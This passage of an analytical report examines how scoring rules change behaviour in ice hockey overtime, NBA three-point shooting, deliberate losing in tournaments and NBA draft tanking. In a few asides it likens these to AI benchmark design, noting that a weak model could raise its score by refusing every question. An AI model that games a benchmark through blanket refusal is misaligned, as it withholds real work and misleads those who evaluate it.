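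*Fit to be Tied* (Abrevaya, 2004) reached a similar conclusion. Its data covered 7,821 matches from 1995–96 to 2001–02, according to Purdue News' *Purdue prof says hockey rule changes miss the goal* (2002). The share of overtimes that ended level fell from 71.1% to 55.5%, and shots on goal in overtime rose from 3.97 to 5.46 per match.

The NHL introduced the point for losing in overtime and cut teams to four skaters in overtime at the same time, so its results cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The American Hockey League, an affiliated minor league, made them at different times. Banerjee and colleagues report Abrevaya's figures for that league, where 68% of overtimes ended level before either change, 59% after the change in points and 55% after the removal of a skater. The change in points therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the fall, assuming nothing else changed how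 often teams scored in overtime.

Later changes in overtime owed more to the number of skaters than to the points, which stayed the same. According to Elite Prospects, the share of overtimes settled without a shootout rose from 44% in 2014–15 to roughly 70% after the league moved to three skaters a side.

Teams have since become more patient. Pidutti reports that shots in three-a-side overtime fell from 38.2 per hour of play in 2021–22 to 31.2 early in 2025–26, while goals rose from 6.1 to 6.7. Players wait for a good chance because a poor shot may give the puck away. The number of shots is therefore an uncertain measure of how hard teams are trying to score. This also applies to Abrevaya's comparison, where the extra space on the ice could also have led to more shots.

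The effect on normal time was smaller. In Abrevaya's data, the share of matches that reached overtime rose from 19.8% to 22.2%. The league wanted fewer draws, which had made up 14.1% of all matches. If teams had reached overtime as often as before, the new rule would have cut that share to 11%, but the actual figure was about 12.3%. The extra overtimes therefore cancelled roughly two-fifths of the possible reduction.

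Banerjee and colleagues found that the increase, from 20.2% to 22.6%, was statistically significant. (Their counts give 19.9% rather than 20.2% for the earlier period, because the share they printed for 1995–96 is a percentage point too high.) Much of the rise came from the last season, 2002–03, without which the average under the new rule is 21.7%.

They also give an example of why attacking may stop being the best choice. Two equal teams choose whether to attack or defend in each of three periods, and each period has at most one goal. If both attack, each has a 25% chance of scoring in a period. If both defend, each has a 5% chance. If only one attacks, its chance is 8.3% and the defending team's is 6.3%. The table shows the resulting average points for a team that keeps to one style throughout, assuming overtime under the new rule always produces a winner.

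| Team | Opponent | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Attacks | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Defends | Attacks | 0.95 | 1.27 |
| Attacks | Defends | 1.05 | 1.38 |
| Defends | Defends | 1.00 | 1.37 |

Under the old rule, a team does better by attacking, whether its opponent attacks or defends. Under the new rule, a team facing an attacking opponent does better by defending, because this raises the chance of overtime from 31% to 65%. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that both teams would defend throughout. Their figures do not quite support this, since a team facing a defensive opponent still does slightly better by attacking.

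Only 47% of overtimes in those years produced a goal, which shrinks the benefit of defending against an attacking opponent from 0.11 points to 0.02. An incentive that small is consistent with a modest rise in overtimes.

Neither study of the NHL had a control group for normal time. Anything else that reduced scoring after 1999 would also have left more matches level after 60 minutes. The share of such matches can change a lot without any change to the points system. Pidutti reports that it rose from 20.7% in 2024–25, the lowest since the league introduced a salary cap in 2005, to 28.1% in the first seven weeks of the following season, and he attributes the rise to teams having become more equal. The increase was more than seven percentage points, compared with under three in the studies of the 1999 rule change. The 2024–25 share was also close to the level before 1999, although the incentive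 to wait is now stronger than it was in the rule's first years.

Evidence from late in matches is more direct. The hockey analyst Gabriel Desjardins found that teams score few goals in the last minutes of the third period when the score is level, according to Carleton University's *Are economics driving NHL's shootout motives*. Coaches have explained why. Peter DeBoer, then coach of the San Jose Sharks, said in a Press Herald article that any coach who is level in the last ten minutes starts to think about securing at least a point. Jon Cooper of the Tampa Bay Lightning said in the same article that both teams play for the point and take few chances. These accounts show that teams wait for overtime, but some caution late in a level match would be normal under the old rule too.

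### Whether teams wait less against direct rivals

The NHL's two conferences offer a better test. In the seasons that Banerjee and colleagues studied, the top eight teams in each conference qualified for the playoffs, which bring in a large part of a club's income. A point for an opponent could therefore hurt a club's chances of qualifying only if the opponent was in the same conference. Teams should be more willing to wait for overtime when they play someone from the other conference. Comparing the two kinds of match within a season also controls for anything that affects scoring across the whole league.

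The expected difference appears in later seasons. In 2010–11 and 2011–12, matches between conferences went to overtime 23% more often than matches within them, according to Sports Illustrated's *The Case for Three-Point Wins* (2013). Lopez (2013), in *Inefficiencies in the National Hockey League's Points System*, examined three of the league's recent points systems. Under the system in force at the time of the study, several teams played a significantly higher proportion of overtime matches against opponents from the other conference. Overtime was also more common in the months before the playoffs, when teams need points more urgently to qualify.

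This is stronger evidence of deliberate waiting than the rise after 1999, because a general decline in scoring would not explain why the opponent's conference matters. But with about 30 teams in the league, a few could show a large difference by chance. Each team also played only 18 matches against the other conference in each of those two seasons, and these matches might differ in other ways, such as travel.

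The model in *Overtime! Rules and Incentives in the National Hockey League* (Easton and Rockerbie, 2005) predicts that teams will collect more points per match against opponents from the other conference, and that the gaps between clubs in the same conference will narrow.

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether teams play overtime differently against opponents from their own conference, since they might be more careful about conceding the second point to a direct rival. In each of the four seasons after the change, overtime was 1 to 6 percentage points more likely to produce a goal when the teams came from different conferences. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the effect was close to zero in the analysis that adjusted for payrolls. This test covers only how teams play once they are in overtime, so it does not contradict the evidence that they reach overtime more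 often against teams from the other conference.

### Making every match worth three points

Norwegian ice hockey's 3-2-1-0 points system gives three points to a team that wins in normal time. If the match goes to overtime or a shootout, the winner gets two points and the loser gets one. For an evenly matched team, waiting for overtime therefore earns 1.5 points on average. Taking more risks to win in normal time earns an average of 3p, where p is the probability that this succeeds, so the break-even probability returns to 50%.

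The overtime loser still gets a point under this system, but it comes out of the three available in every match, while in the NHL it is added to the usual two. The loser's point makes teams seek overtime when it raises their average result there above what they would average by settling the match in regulation time. A benchmark that gave credit for abstaining would likewise have to set that credit low enough, compared with the credit for a correct answer, that models still answer when their answer is probably correct.

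*Bradley-Terry Modeling with Multiple Game Outcomes with Applications to College Hockey* (2021) notes that the International Ice Hockey Federation (IIHF) adopted 3-2-1-0 in 2006. Many leagues followed. According to the IIHF, the first top-level tournament to use it was the 2007 World U20 Championship in Sweden. *Effects of Rule Changes and Three-point System in NHL* (Marek, 2017) lists the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Russia, Switzerland and Sweden among the countries whose leagues have introduced a three-point system. The Professional Women's Hockey League in North America also uses it, according to the Canadian Olympic Committee.

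The closest comparison with the NHL is the Swiss league, which in 2006–07 copied the overtime point and the reduction to four skaters, and also introduced three points for a win in normal time. Franck and Theiler (2008), in *One for sure or three maybe*, compared the two leagues and found support for the prediction that the overtime point increases the number of overtimes and that the three-point win counteracts this. Because the Swiss league made all the changes at once, its own results show only their combined effect. Attributing the difference from the NHL to the three-point win assumes that Swiss teams would otherwise have responded to the overtime point as NHL teams did.

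Banerjee and colleagues were less optimistic. They applied a three-point win to their example of two equal teams and concluded that some teams would still defend. However, their calculation gives a defeat in normal time minus one point, while the proposal gives it zero. With zero, a team facing an attacking opponent gets 1.50 points by attacking and 1.42 by defending, and attacking is also better against a defensive opponent. The incentives are then the same as under the rule before 1999, with larger numbers, so their proof for that rule applies. The theoretical case for 3-2-1-0 is therefore stronger than their paper suggests, although direct evidence from leagues is limited.

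In 2004 the NHL considered awarding three points for a win in normal time, but it shelved the idea during the dispute that cancelled the 2004–05 season, and the club owners rejected it in February 2007, according to the Ice Hockey Wiki.

The existing rule benefits the clubs. It keeps the standings close until late in the season, which Elite Prospects describes as part of the design, so more supporters stay interested in the playoff race. It also makes ordinary teams look successful. Grantland's *Who's Laughing Now?* counted 12 of the 30 teams with more wins than losses of any kind, but 23 with at least half of their available points, which an owner or manager can present as a winning record. These are commentators' explanations and do not establish what persuaded the owners.

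The rule can also reward teams that win less often. In 2011–12 the Florida Panthers won their division with a record 18 defeats in overtime or shootouts, while three teams with more wins missed the playoffs, as The Hockey Writers point out. However, Sound of Hockey's *Do tight NHL standings strengthen the case for a three-point model?* concludes that 3-2-1-0 would have little effect on which teams make the playoffs and would not spread out the crowded standings, though teams might gradually change how they play once a win in normal time was worth more.

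## Basketball: the three-point line

Ice hockey teams changed how they played overtime within a season of the NHL's new rule. Teams in the National Basketball Association (NBA), the main North American league, took decades to respond fully to a rule that made a long shot worth three points instead of two. At first, players missed too many long shots for them to be worth taking. By the early 1990s a long shot probably earned more points on average than a two-point attempt, but another 25 years passed before long shots made up a third of all shots.

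The three-point line is an arc on the court, 23 feet 9 inches from the basket at the top and 22 feet in the corners. The American Basketball Association (ABA), a rival to the NBA, had used one since its first season in 1967–68. Its commissioner, George Mikan, hoped that the long shot would give smaller players a chance to score and would draw defenders away from the basket. When the ABA ran out of money in 1976, the NBA took in four of its teams but did not adopt the line until 1979, at first for a one-year trial. Many people thought it was a gimmick.

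### When the long shot began to pay

If a player makes two-pointers with probability p₂ and three-pointers with probability p₃, the two shots earn 2p₂ and 3p₃ points on average. The three-pointer is better when

p₃ > (2/3) × p₂.

A three-pointer that goes in 32% of the time yields the same average points as a two-pointer that goes in 48% of the time. This comparison leaves out free throws, which players win more often near the basket, so it slightly overstates the case for three-pointers.

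NBA players were well short of that mark in the early years, so most teams were right to avoid the shot. League-wide accuracy had dropped to 23.8% by the fourth season and did not reach 30% until the eighth, according to CelticsLife's *The NBA’s Three-point Field Goal turns a sprightly “Four-Oh”* (2019). At 23.8%, a three-pointer earns an average of 0.71 points, less than a two-pointer that goes in 36% of the time. The ABA had not reached break-even either, and most of its teams were also right to avoid the shot. In the league's ninth and last season, teams took 3.9 three-pointers per game and made 29.5% of them, according to Basketball Reference's *ABA League Averages*. Given their accuracy on two-pointers, they needed to make about 32% to break even.

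In 1992–93, the NBA's fourteenth season with the three-point line, three-point accuracy reached 33.6%. A three-point attempt then earned 1.01 points on average, so a two-pointer had to go in more than half the time to match it. The three-pointer probably became the better choice on average around then, and it was clearly better by 1997–98. The table below uses CelticsLife's figures for the first three seasons and, for 2025–26, figures calculated from StatMuse's totals for 25 of the 30 teams.

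| Season | Two-pointers made | Break-even for a three-pointer | Three-pointers made | Points per two-pointer | Points per three-pointer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | 47.0% | 31.3% | 34.6% | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| 2007–08 | 48.4% | 32.3% | 36.2% | 0.97 | 1.09 |
| 2017–18 | 51.0% | 34.0% | 36.2% | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| 2025–26 | 55.0% | 36.7% | 35.9% | 1.10 | 1.08 |

By 2025–26 the advantage had disappeared, roughly as one would expect once teams had made full use of it. *Efficient Frontier Optimization of NBA Shot Selection Using Markov Reward Processes* (2026) models the points a team can expect from different mixes of shots and concludes that NBA offences are already very close to the most efficient mix.

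### Four decades of growth

Most of the figures below for attempts per game are team averages for the season from The New Leaf Journal, a blog, divided by the 82 games of a normal season. The blog covers every season up to January 2025. The 2024–25 figure is from WBUR (2025), and the 2025–26 figure combines StatMuse's totals with those for four more teams in Statitudes' *2025-26 Mega Statistical Recap*. The 2014–15 accuracy figure is from the Star Tribune's *Bombs away*.

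| Season | Three-pointers attempted per team per game | Share of all shots | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–80 | 2.8 | 3% | under 30% |
| 1982–83 | 2.3 | 3% | 23.8% |
| 1986–87 | 4.7 | 5% | 30% |
| 1992–93 | 9.0 | 10% | 33.6% |
| 1997–98 | 12.7 | 16% | 34.6% |
| 2007–08 | 18.1 | 22% | 36.2% |
| 2014–15 | 22.4 | 27% | 35.0% |
| 2017–18 | 29.0 | 34% | 36.2% |
| 2021–22 | 35.2 | 40% | 35% |
| 2024–25 | 37.6 | 42% | 36% |
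| 2025–26 | about 37 | about 42% | 36% |

Three-point attempts fell from 2.8 per game in the first season to 2.0 in the second. The two teams in the 1980 NBA Finals made only one three-pointer between them. Attempts then grew slowly until the mid-2010s. Apart from a jump in the 1990s, when the league moved the line closer, the three largest yearly increases in three-pointers' share of shots came in succession between 2015–16 and 2018–19, according to The Ringer's *The 3-Point Boom Is Far From Over* (2019).

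### Why teams took so long

The early delay came mainly from a lack of skill. Players who had grown up without the line had little reason to practise from that distance, and coaches could not use the rule until enough players could shoot from there. An error penalty on an AI benchmark also requires a skill, because a model must be able to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

Three-point shooting spread to players who had previously stayed near the basket. Zhang (2026) reports in *The Shot That Changed Everything* that the average centre, usually the tallest player on a team, took 0.1 three-pointers per game in 2010–11 and 2.3 by 2025. Coaches also found easier places for weaker shooters to stand. According to ShotTracker's *The Corner 3*, Al-Farouq Aminu made 26.3% of his three-pointers over three seasons, then 36.1% in his first season with the Portland Trail Blazers, who regularly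 placed him in the corners. The first figure comes from only 114 shots, so part of the improvement may be luck. Recruitment also seems to have shifted towards three-point shooters. In 2025–26, his first season, Kon Knueppel of the Charlotte Hornets took 642 three-pointers, 92 more than any previous newcomer, according to Statitudes.

Lack of skill is a weaker explanation for the years after the early 1990s, when the average three-pointer was already worth more than the average two-pointer. However, the average covers only the shots teams chose to take. If teams let only their best shooters try, and only when unguarded, additional three-pointers would have been worth less than the average one. Between 1997–98 and 2017–18, attempts more than doubled and accuracy still rose, which suggests that teams had been passing up good shots. But players may have become better shooters over those 20 years,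 and the league's totals cannot separate the two explanations.

Coaching habit probably played a part. *On Optimal Offensive Strategies in Basketball* (2015) quotes Alex Rucker, an analyst with the Toronto Raptors, as saying that coaches prefer a mid-range shot with a 42% chance of going in to a three-pointer with a 28% chance. Both are worth 0.84 points on average, so the preference doesn't reduce scoring at those odds. It does if a coach also turns down three-pointers that go in 35% of the time, which are worth 1.05 points. The Raptors' analysts agreed unanimously that every team should shoot more three-pointers, even the Houston Rockets, who were on course for a record number, but Rucker said the Raptors' coaches did not support this. The paper uses a game-theoretic model to argue that relying mainly on three-pointers is not always best.

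*The Anatomy of the Three-Point Shot* (2016) analysed shot locations over two seasons and found that players clearly preferred shooting from just outside the line to shooting from just inside it, even though accuracy in the two zones was statistically identical. This is the best evidence that the rule itself drives behaviour, because the shots are almost equally difficult and differ mainly in how many points they earn. A general improvement in long-range shooting would not produce a sudden change at the line.

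The evidence that teams copied winners is less convincing. Bleacher Report observed in 2013 that six of the previous seven champions had averaged at least 18.5 three-pointers per game. The league average in those seasons was between 17 and 20, so the figure does not show that champions relied on the shot much more than other teams. Copying fits the timing better after 2015, when the Golden State Warriors won the title with Stephen Curry, one of the best long-range shooters in the sport's history. Front Office Sports credits that team with establishing the value of the three-pointer, and the league's fastest growth in its use followed soon afterwards. But teams were also using more data in those years, which could explain the same growth.

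The Boston Celtics' poor results in 2002–03 may have discouraged other teams from shooting more three-pointers. Boston took a third of its shots from three-point range that season, a share that the league as a whole did not reach for another 15 years. The New Leaf Journal notes that the team ranked 24th of 29 in points per possession. Boston had followed the incentive before it had enough accurate shooters. Antoine Walker, who took more three-pointers than anyone else in the league, made 32.3% of them, when the league average was 34.9%. The next season, the league-wide share of shots taken from three-point range rose by only half a percentage point.

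### Three seasons with a shorter line

For the 1994–95 season the NBA moved the whole line to 22 feet from the basket, hoping to reverse a decline in scoring. It restored the old distance three years later. Shots kept the same point values throughout, so the change affected only the chance of making them.

| Season | Distance at the top of the arc | Attempts per team per game | Share of all shots |
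|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–94 | 23 ft 9 in | 9.9 | 11.7% |
| 1994–95 | 22 ft | 15.3 | 18.8% |
| 1995–96 | 22 ft | 16.0 | 20.0% |
| 1996–97 | 22 ft | 16.8 | 21.2% |
| 1997–98 | 23 ft 9 in | 12.7 | 15.9% |

Three-point attempts rose by 55% in the first season with the shorter line, and accuracy rose from 33.3% to 35.9%. When the old line returned, attempts fell by 24% in one season and accuracy fell to 34.6%. There was no control group, but the reversal makes a coincidental trend an unlikely explanation. Some of the rise in attempts was relabelling, because a shot from 22 and a half feet had previously counted as a two-pointer and now counted as a three-pointer.

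Teams thus responded within one season when their players could make the shot. Players had already practised from 22 feet, which had always been the distance in the corners. This supports the view that attempts stayed low in the 1980s more because players lacked the skill than because teams failed to notice the rule.

Teams took 2.8 more three-pointers per game after the experiment than before it, which CelticsLife sees as a lasting effect. But attempts had been growing by about 0.7 per game each season in the five years before 1994. At that rate, they would have reached 12.6 four seasons later, close to the 12.7 of 1997–98, so three years of extra practice made little visible difference. Attempts did not pass their 1996–97 level until 2006–07.

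### The decline of the mid-range shot

As teams took more three-pointers, they cut back on long two-pointers more than on shots at the basket. *The Anatomy of Corner 3s in the NBA* (2021) values a two-pointer from 20 feet at 0.9 points and a three-pointer from the corner, only two feet further out, at 1.14. Three-pointers from elsewhere on the arc earn about 0.12 points less than those from the corner, but more than the 20-foot two-pointer. In 2013, Grantland's *CourtVision* described the mid-range shot as losing popularity, with Houston leading the way, although it called talk of the shot's death exaggerated. *Expected Points Above Average* (2024) dates the shift to the 2012–13 season, when mid-range attempts began to fall as three-pointers from the arc increased.

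The change also affected star players who were good at mid-range shots. Boston's Jayson Tatum used to split his shots about evenly between close range, mid-range and three-point range, according to The Ringer (2024). Early in the 2024–25 season, 54% of his shots were three-pointers and 19% were from mid-range. His team took 61 three-pointers on opening night.

Two-pointers now go in much more often than in the 1990s because teams have mostly stopped taking the ones least likely to succeed. *Expected Points Above Average* found that accuracy from each part of the court stayed fairly constant, rising slightly close to the basket. Overall accuracy barely reflects the improvement in scoring. Players made 45% of all their shots in 1997–98 and 46% in 2017–18, but the average points per shot rose from 0.96 to 1.04.

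People often complain that every team now plays the same way. Differences between teams have narrowed in relative terms. By The New Leaf Journal's count, the team that attempted the most three-pointers took 79% more than the average in 2002–03 and 21% more in 2023–24. In 2025–26 the Sacramento Kings took the fewest, 30 per game, which was more than the average team had taken eight years earlier. However, *Efficient Frontier Optimization of NBA Shot Selection Using Markov Reward Processes* still finds stark contrasts in style. Teams' best shot mixes differ less than the mixes they actually use, so better optimisation could make teams more alike.

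Australia's National Basketball League made a similar switch with a poorer result. *Why today's NBL players shoot worse than the 1990s* reports that three-point accuracy fell from 37.8% in 1990 to 33.2% in 2025–26, which reduced the average return from a three-point attempt from 1.13 points to 1.00. Part of the fall may be because the international three-point line moved back half a metre from 2010.

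Commentators have proposed several ways to reduce the number of three-pointers in the NBA. Kirk Goldsberry, an analyst known for maps of where players shoot, told Front Office Sports that the league should move the top of the arc further from the basket, as the women's league, college basketball and the international federation have done this century. The Ringer's *22 Increasingly Unhinged Ways to Fix the NBA* (2026), a collection of its writers' wishes, includes other ideas for changing the line.

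Moving the line back slightly might not bring back the mid-range shot. If a 20-foot two-pointer yields 0.9 points on average, a three-pointer remains the better choice until its accuracy falls below 30%, and players now make 36%. After the league moved the line back by up to 21 inches in 1997, accuracy was only 1.3 percentage points lower than in the first season at the shorter distance. That drop understates how much harder the shot became, because weaker shooters probably took fewer threes, but they are also the players a longer line would be most likely to deter. Goldsberry's change would also leave the corners, where the three-pointer is most valuable, unchanged. The NBA has revised its draft lottery several times to discourage teams from losing on purpose, but it hasn't moved the three-point line since 1997.

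## Tournament rules under which losing paid

Under the scoring rules in the previous sections, winning a match was always worth more than losing it. That can change when a result also affects something outside the match, such as qualification, the next opponent or the right to sign a young star. The NBA's draft, for example, decides which teams get first choice of the new players each summer, and for most of its history a team has been able to improve its place in the draft order by losing. If competitors can tell when losing would help them, some will try to lose. An AI benchmark has a similar defect if a weak model can raise its score by refusing every question.

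### An own goal to win by two

In January 1994 Barbados, Grenada and Puerto Rico played in a qualifying group for the Caribbean Cup, a football tournament for national teams. Only the group winner would advance. The organisers wanted every match to have a winner, so a match level after 90 minutes went to extra time, which ended with the first goal. That goal counted double, according to RSSSF's record of the results, *Shell Caribbean Cup 1994*. The table below shows the standings before the last match, between Barbados and Grenada.

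| Team | Played | Goals for and against | Goal difference | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grenada | 1 | 2–0 | +2 | 3 |
| Puerto Rico | 2 | 1–2 | −1 | 3 |
| Barbados | 1 | 0–1 | −1 | 0 |

Barbados had to win by two goals. That would leave all three teams on three points, with Barbados ahead on goal difference, at +1 to Grenada's 0. A one-goal win would leave Grenada ahead, at +1 to Barbados's 0. The double goal had helped create this situation, because Grenada's only goal against Puerto Rico had come in extra time and counted as two. If it had counted as one, a one-goal win for Barbados would have left all three teams level on goal difference.

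| Minute | Score, Barbados first | Who would advance if nobody scored again |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 83rd | 2–0 | Barbados |
| 83rd | 2–1 | Grenada |
| 87th | 2–2 | Undecided, with extra time to follow |
| 94th | 3–2, counted as 4–2 | Barbados |

*When Sports Rules Go Awry* (Kendall and Lenten, 2016) describes a match in which Barbados needed to beat Grenada by two goals. Barbados led 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. Barbados attacked for a few minutes without success. Then a Barbados defender and the goalkeeper passed the ball between them, and the defender put it into his own net. At 2–2 the match would go to extra time, where a single goal would count as two and give Barbados the margin it needed.

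As a rough calculation, suppose each team scores at an average rate of 1.5 goals per 90 minutes. Barbados then had about a 5% chance of scoring in the last three minutes, but about a 32% chance of scoring first in 30 minutes of extra time. The own goal was therefore the better choice if Barbados had more than about a 15% chance of keeping the score at 2–2 until the end of normal time. If neither team scored in extra time, Barbados would probably have gone out even if it won the penalty shoot-out, since a shoot-out win in another group seems to have counted as only one goal.

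Grenada now needed a goal at either end. It would advance with a 3–2 win, and also with a 3–2 defeat, because losing by one was good enough. Its players headed for their own net from the restart. The Barbadians had expected this, and half of them defended Grenada's goal while the others defended their own. They held out, and Barbados scored the winner in the 94th minute. (Kendall and Lenten date the match to 25 January, but RSSSF gives 27 January and lists Grenada's match against Puerto Rico on the 25th. A popular version of the story that Snopes quotes wrongly has Barbados winning on penalties.)

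Sudden death decided five matches in that qualifying round, and only this one seems to have gone wrong. The double goal causes trouble only when a team needs to win by two and leads by one near the end, so the organisers could have watched many matches without noticing the flaw. Kendall and Lenten suggest the organisers could have found it beforehand by working through possible situations in close matches or by running simulations.

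### Choosing an opponent at the 2012 Olympics

The 2012 Olympic badminton tournament opened with a group stage instead of a straight knockout. In the women's doubles, the top two pairs in each group reached the quarter-finals. Group winners played runners-up from other groups, which should have given every pair a reason to finish first.

Kendall and Lenten explain why this failed in Group A. A Chinese pair and a South Korean pair had each won both of their matches and had already qualified. Their match against each other would only decide who finished first. The winner would play the runner-up in Group C, and the loser would play the winner of that group. But another Chinese pair had already finished second in Group D, which put it in the same half of the draw as the winner of Group A. The runner-up in Group A could not meet that pair before the final.

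Suppose a pair that wins Group A has an 80% chance of winning its quarter-final and a 40% chance of winning its semi-final, so it reaches the final 32% of the time. If finishing second changes those chances to 65% and 60%, the pair reaches the final 39% of the time. The Chinese pair had another reason to lose, because two Chinese pairs in opposite halves of the draw could win both gold and silver for China.

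Both pairs tried to lose. In Group C, another South Korean pair then tried to lose to an Indonesian pair, which Kendall and Lenten interpret as an attempt to upset the plan. Officials disqualified all four pairs, charging them with not using their best efforts to win and with conduct abusive or detrimental to the sport.

Officials disqualified the pairs for a lack of effort, but this did not change the draw that had given them a reason to lose. Kendall and Lenten suggest drawing the quarter-finals only after all the group matches. For the 2016 Games, the sport's world federation introduced a second draw to place the runners-up. A pair could still choose to finish second, but it would no longer know whom it would face.

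Kendall and Lenten doubt that playing the last group matches at the same time would have helped, because the top two pairs in groups A and C had already qualified. However, the pairs in Group A knew which half of the draw to avoid only because Group D had finished. If all the groups had played their last matches at the same time, those pairs would not have known this.

### Punishing players instead of changing the rule

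Sports authorities have been inconsistent about punishing competitors who follow a faulty incentive. FIFA took no action against Barbados, because the team was seeking the best outcome under the rules, and the organisers never used the double goal again. In 1998 an Indonesian player, Mursyid Effendi, scored a deliberate own goal against Thailand in a South-East Asian championship. Both teams had already reached the semi-finals, where the group winner would play the hosts, Vietnam, and the runner-up would play Singapore, which seemed the easier opponent. FIFA fined both teams $40,000 and banned Effendi from international football for life. Both own goals improved the team's prospects in the tournament, but Indonesia was trying to lose its match, whereas Barbados had scored its own goal in order to win.

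In 1979 Somerset needed only to avoid a heavy defeat against Worcestershire to reach the quarter-finals of a one-day English cricket competition. Somerset's captain, Brian Rose, ended his team's innings after one over, with one run scored, and Worcestershire won ten balls later. The match took 18 minutes, including a ten-minute break. Rose had checked with the Test and County Cricket Board that this was within the laws, but the board's disciplinary committee voted 17 to 1 to expel Somerset from the competition.

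Officials must also be able to recognise deliberate losing before they can punish it. At the 2014 basketball World Cup, Australia led Angola 42–29 at half-time, rested its key players and lost 91–83. The defeat left Australia third in its group, so it could not meet the United States until the semi-finals. Australia lost to Turkey by one point in the next round, and an investigation later cleared the team of losing to Angola on purpose. Australia had much the same incentive to lose as the badminton pairs, but teams also rest players for legitimate reasons. If officials punish only obvious cases, competitors have a reason to lose less obviously. An AI leaderboard that banned an advantageous tactic without changing its scoring rule would have the same problem.

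### Three seasons under three draft rules

The NBA has faced this problem for more than 40 years. In its draft, teams take turns choosing new players, and weaker teams generally choose earlier to help them catch up. One outstanding player can transform a basketball team, so an early pick can be worth far more than a few wins at the end of a poor season. Deliberately losing to get an earlier pick is known as tanking.

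From 1966 to 1984, NBA teams drafted players in reverse order of their results, except that the worst teams in the two conferences tossed a coin for the first pick. In 1983–84 several teams appeared to be trying to finish last in the hope of drafting Hakeem Olajuwon, a college star. The Houston Rockets lost 17 of their last 22 games, according to CBS Sports' *Complete history of the NBA Draft Lottery*. In one late defeat they kept the veteran Elvin Hayes on court for all 53 minutes, although he had averaged less than 13 minutes a game that season. Houston won the coin toss and chose Olajuwon.

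In June 1984 the league announced a lottery in which all seven teams that missed the playoffs would have an equal chance at each pick. Once a team was out of contention, losing could no longer help it. But the weakest team might now choose seventh, and from 1987 the league drew only the first three picks, leaving the other teams to choose in reverse order of their records. In 1990 it also weighted the lottery. The worst of 11 teams received 11 of the 66 balls, the next worst 10, and so on down to one for the best.

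In *Losing to win* (2002), Taylor and Trogdon used these changes to test whether teams lose on purpose. They examined all regular-season games in 1983–84, 1984–85 and 1989–90 to see whether teams became more likely to lose once they could no longer reach the playoffs. Such teams are usually weak and may lose without trying to, so the model adjusted for where the game took place, both teams' current winning percentages, and whether either had already secured a playoff place or been eliminated. These details come from *Why Losing is Winning in the National Basketball Association* (2003), a student thesis that adapted the model for a later season.

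| Season | Rule for the first pick | Worst team's chance | Chance of the best team outside the playoffs | Eliminated teams' odds of losing, compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–84 | Coin toss between the worst in each conference | 50% | 0% | About 2.5 times as high |
| 1984–85 | Equal lottery | 14.3% | 14.3% | No significant difference |
| 1989–90 | Weighted lottery | 16.7% | 1.5% | About 2.2 times as high |

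Baylor University's research announcement, *Are NBA Teams 'Losing to Win?'*, describes eliminated teams as two and a half times more likely to lose. That figure must refer to odds, because a team that would already lose half the time can't become two and a half times as likely to lose. If its odds of losing rise from even to 2.5 to 1, its chance of losing rises from 50% to 71%, compared with 69% at odds of 2.2 to 1.

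Losing by eliminated teams rose and fell as the rule changed, which is strong evidence that the rule mattered. Eliminated teams may also lose because of injuries, low morale or trying out young players, but these reasons applied in 1984–85 too. A general trend could explain the pattern only if it disappeared and returned when the rule changed. The finding of no difference in 1984–85 is the weakest evidence, because eliminated teams play few games in any one season. In 2001–02, the season that the thesis analysed, they accounted for about 5% of the observations. Moderate deliberate losing under the equal lottery could therefore have gone undetected.

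Price, Soebbing and colleagues (2010), in *Tournament Incentives, League Policy, and NBA Team Performance Revisited*, extended the analysis to every game from 1977 to 2007. They also found that teams were more likely to lose on purpose late in the season when the draft gave them the most reason to finish last.

Deliberate losing returned in 1989–90. Dropping one place in the standings added only 1.5 percentage points to a team's chance of the first pick, but it also improved the team's position among the picks that the lottery did not decide. *The Evolution of Draft Lotteries in Professional Sports* calculated the average draft position each team could expect under the weighted lotteries then in use, and found it almost the same as with no lottery.

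### From flatter odds to a penalty for finishing last

In 1993 the Orlando Magic won the NBA draft lottery for the second year running, with only one of the 66 balls. Other teams complained that the draft was failing to help weak teams, and the league raised the worst team's chance of the first pick to 25%. This increased the reward for finishing last, but no team planned several losing seasons around it until the Philadelphia 76ers started doing so in 2013.

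CBS Sports suggests that losing by then cost teams less money because they relied less on ticket sales. The league's national television income had grown from $9 million a season in the mid-1970s to $942.5 million.

In 2014, only 17 of the 30 teams voted for a proposal to flatten the odds, six short of the required majority. A milder version passed in 2017 and, from the 2019 draft, gave each of the three worst teams a 14% chance of the first pick. The table shows how many percentage points a team gained by dropping one place, calculated from the odds listed by CBS Sports.

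| Drop in the standings | 2005–2018 drafts | 2019–2026 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Second-worst to worst | 5.1 | 0 |
| Fourth-worst to third-worst | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Seventh-worst to sixth-worst | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Ninth-worst to eighth-worst | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Tenth-worst to ninth-worst | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Twelfth-worst to eleventh-worst | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The benefit of losing one more game depends on how much a team gains by dropping a place. The reform reduced that gain for the seven worst teams and raised it only for teams ranked ninth-worst or better. CBS Sports argues that the reform spread tanking to the middle of the lottery, because every position from fourth-worst to thirteenth-worst now had a better chance of the first pick than before, but a better chance at a given position does not by itself reward a team for dropping further. CBS Sports argues more convincingly that finishing last offered some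 protection against a bad draw, because the league now drew four picks instead of three and the third-worst team could fall as low as seventh.

Play-by-play data from the seasons before and after the change suggest that it worked at first. In the second half of 2017–18, the six worst teams increasingly used lineups that did worse than others available in the same game. This pattern disappeared in 2018–19, even though the players in the next draft looked better. But the worst teams' records were also further apart that season, so a single defeat was less likely to change their order. With only one season on each side and no control group, the data cannot separate the effect of the rule change from the effect of these wider gaps.

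Sports Illustrated's *NBA Officially Passes new Draft Lottery Changes, Anti-Tanking Rules* judges that the 2019 system largely worked, but CBS Sports calls tanking an epidemic and says nine of the ten teams that missed the postseason in 2025–26 arguably took part. Over one stretch of that season, those nine teams won 12 games and lost 167 against the other 21 teams. CBS Sports also blames new contract rules that encouraged good players to stay with their teams, leaving the draft as one of the few ways to acquire a star. Tanking could therefore have increased even if the flatter odds discouraged it. In February 2026 the league fined the Utah Jazz $500,000 and the Indiana Pacers $100,000, and announced that it would also change the rules.

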